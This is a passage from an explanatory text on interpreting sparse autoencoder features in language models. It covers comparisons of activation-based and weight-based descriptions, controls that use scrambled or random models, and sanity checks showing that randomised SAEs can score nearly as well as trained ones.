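One of their examples shows why the two kinds of evidence can complement each other. A feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words about war. Neither half is a good description by itself, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The authors compared the activation-based and weight-based descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand, considering descriptions that had passed both tests:

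| Relation between the descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The weights suggest a broader concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Even among descriptions that passed both tests, fewer than half matched closely. A mismatch between a feature's two plots is therefore common in larger models, often because the feature's inputs and outputs differ rather than because the feature is bad.

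Researchers can also use the weights to find text that activates a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 features that had never fired in a public database and built prompts from the tokens that the features promoted or suppressed. Among the residual-stream features, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of the features from MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. These inputs are strange, and Gemma's tied embeddings may explain why single tokens work so well. The result shows that some of these features can fire, but not that they do anything useful in ordinary text.

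### What dictionary learning finds in a scrambled model

Interventions can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether the neat pattern in an activation spectrum plot comes from something the model learned or only from the text. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of model A, which keeps the same numbers in each matrix but destroys their arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

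Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code or LaTeX (a system for typesetting mathematics). The team couldn't find a sensible interpretation for any feature that wasn't tied to one token, and concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

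The automated scores for predicting activations gave the opposite ranking, with a higher median for the scrambled model. To find out why, the team separated out single-token features, those whose strongest activation fell on the same token in all 20 examples from the top activation interval. The scrambled model had more of these features, and they were more consistent, often firing on the same token even at their weakest, which made their activations easy to predict. Among the remaining features, those from the trained model scored higher, while those from the scrambled model scored about as well as polysemantic neurons.

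In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this control on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of three random versions. One version was the model before any training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the embeddings and unembeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding each time the token appeared.

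For 100 features per SAE, a language model used a description of the feature to classify whether marked tokens were the ones that activated it. Its accuracy was close to chance for the noise inputs. For the random models, its accuracy was often close to that for the trained model, though the gap was larger for the smallest models than for the largest. The random models also gave results similar to the trained model's on several measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations.

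Heap and colleagues state that the 2023 scores separated trained from random models. That is true of the human ratings and the logit test but not of the automated activation score, so the two studies agree more than this remark suggests.

### Why both results can hold

A random network can keep track of which token it is reading. Suppose that the input $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few directions from a long list, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

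$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions, but the same sparse list $\mathbf{z}$ describes the result, so an SAE may be able to recover $\mathbf{z}$ whether $W$ is trained or random. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that a random network with a ReLU can also make its outputs look sparser than its inputs. They don't determine which effect matters more in transformers.

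An average score then hides a difference in the kind of features. Suppose 70% of a random model's features fire on single tokens and score 0.9, while the rest are jumbled and score 0.3. In the trained model, suppose 30% fire on single tokens and score 0.9, while the rest respond to contexts and score 0.7. The means are 0.72 and 0.76, which is close to a tie as in the Pythia study. The medians are 0.9 and 0.7, so the random model comes out ahead, as it did in 2023. (These figures are invented too.)

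A measure of how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens supports this explanation. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained Pythia models, as expected if later features are more abstract, but tended to stay lower in the random models. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had an accurate description.

A clean activation spectrum plot isn't enough to show learned computation. A model with random weights could have a feature that fires on every `\xd8` byte and nothing else, and nearly every bar in its plot would have the colour for Arabic because that byte usually belongs to Arabic script. A feature that fires on CAT inside a DNA sequence but not in ALLOCATION is harder to explain this way, because the token is the same and only the context differs. The most useful features for showing learned computation respond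 to many different tokens with something in common, or to one token only in certain contexts.

The same caution applies to activation correlations between models. Two separately scrambled models could each give a feature for "span", and the two features' activations would match almost perfectly. The 0.91 correlation between the Arabic features in models A and B therefore shows that the feature is reproducible, but does not by itself show that either transformer had to learn it.

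Logit evidence better distinguished the trained model from the scrambled one. In the test where Claude judged which tokens could come next, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's features and 50%, or chance, for the scrambled model's. Claude had seen the top ten raised tokens in both cases, so seeing them can't produce a high score by itself, though it may have inflated the 74%.

We should expect chance performance after shuffling the output weights, since nothing then connects a feature's direction to related tokens. The control shows that the SAE doesn't create coherent logit weights by itself. It is stricter than scrambling only the middle of a model with tied embeddings, where a feature for "span" could still have a high logit weight for "span" because the shared matrix would be intact.

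### Random features in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed every decoder direction at a random value and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder directions at random values instead; these largely determine when each feature fires. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

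On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these handicapped SAEs came close to fully trained ones. Their headline scores were 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features identify known concepts. On a test that uses features to make targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the handicapped SAEs scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. So passing a test based on intervention doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the model's own features either. A method choosing among tens of thousands of directions may find some that work for an edit, even if no single direction means much.

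The third version, which matched the trained SAE on interpretability, is less random than it sounds, because its decoder can still learn a good deal within the limit. A cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times the vector's length. By comparison, two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

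Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones. Arabic script and DNA are rare in the Pile, so a sharp second mode in the logit weights, along with ablations that worsen predictions of the expected tokens, is better evidence for those features than the SAE's overall reconstruction score.
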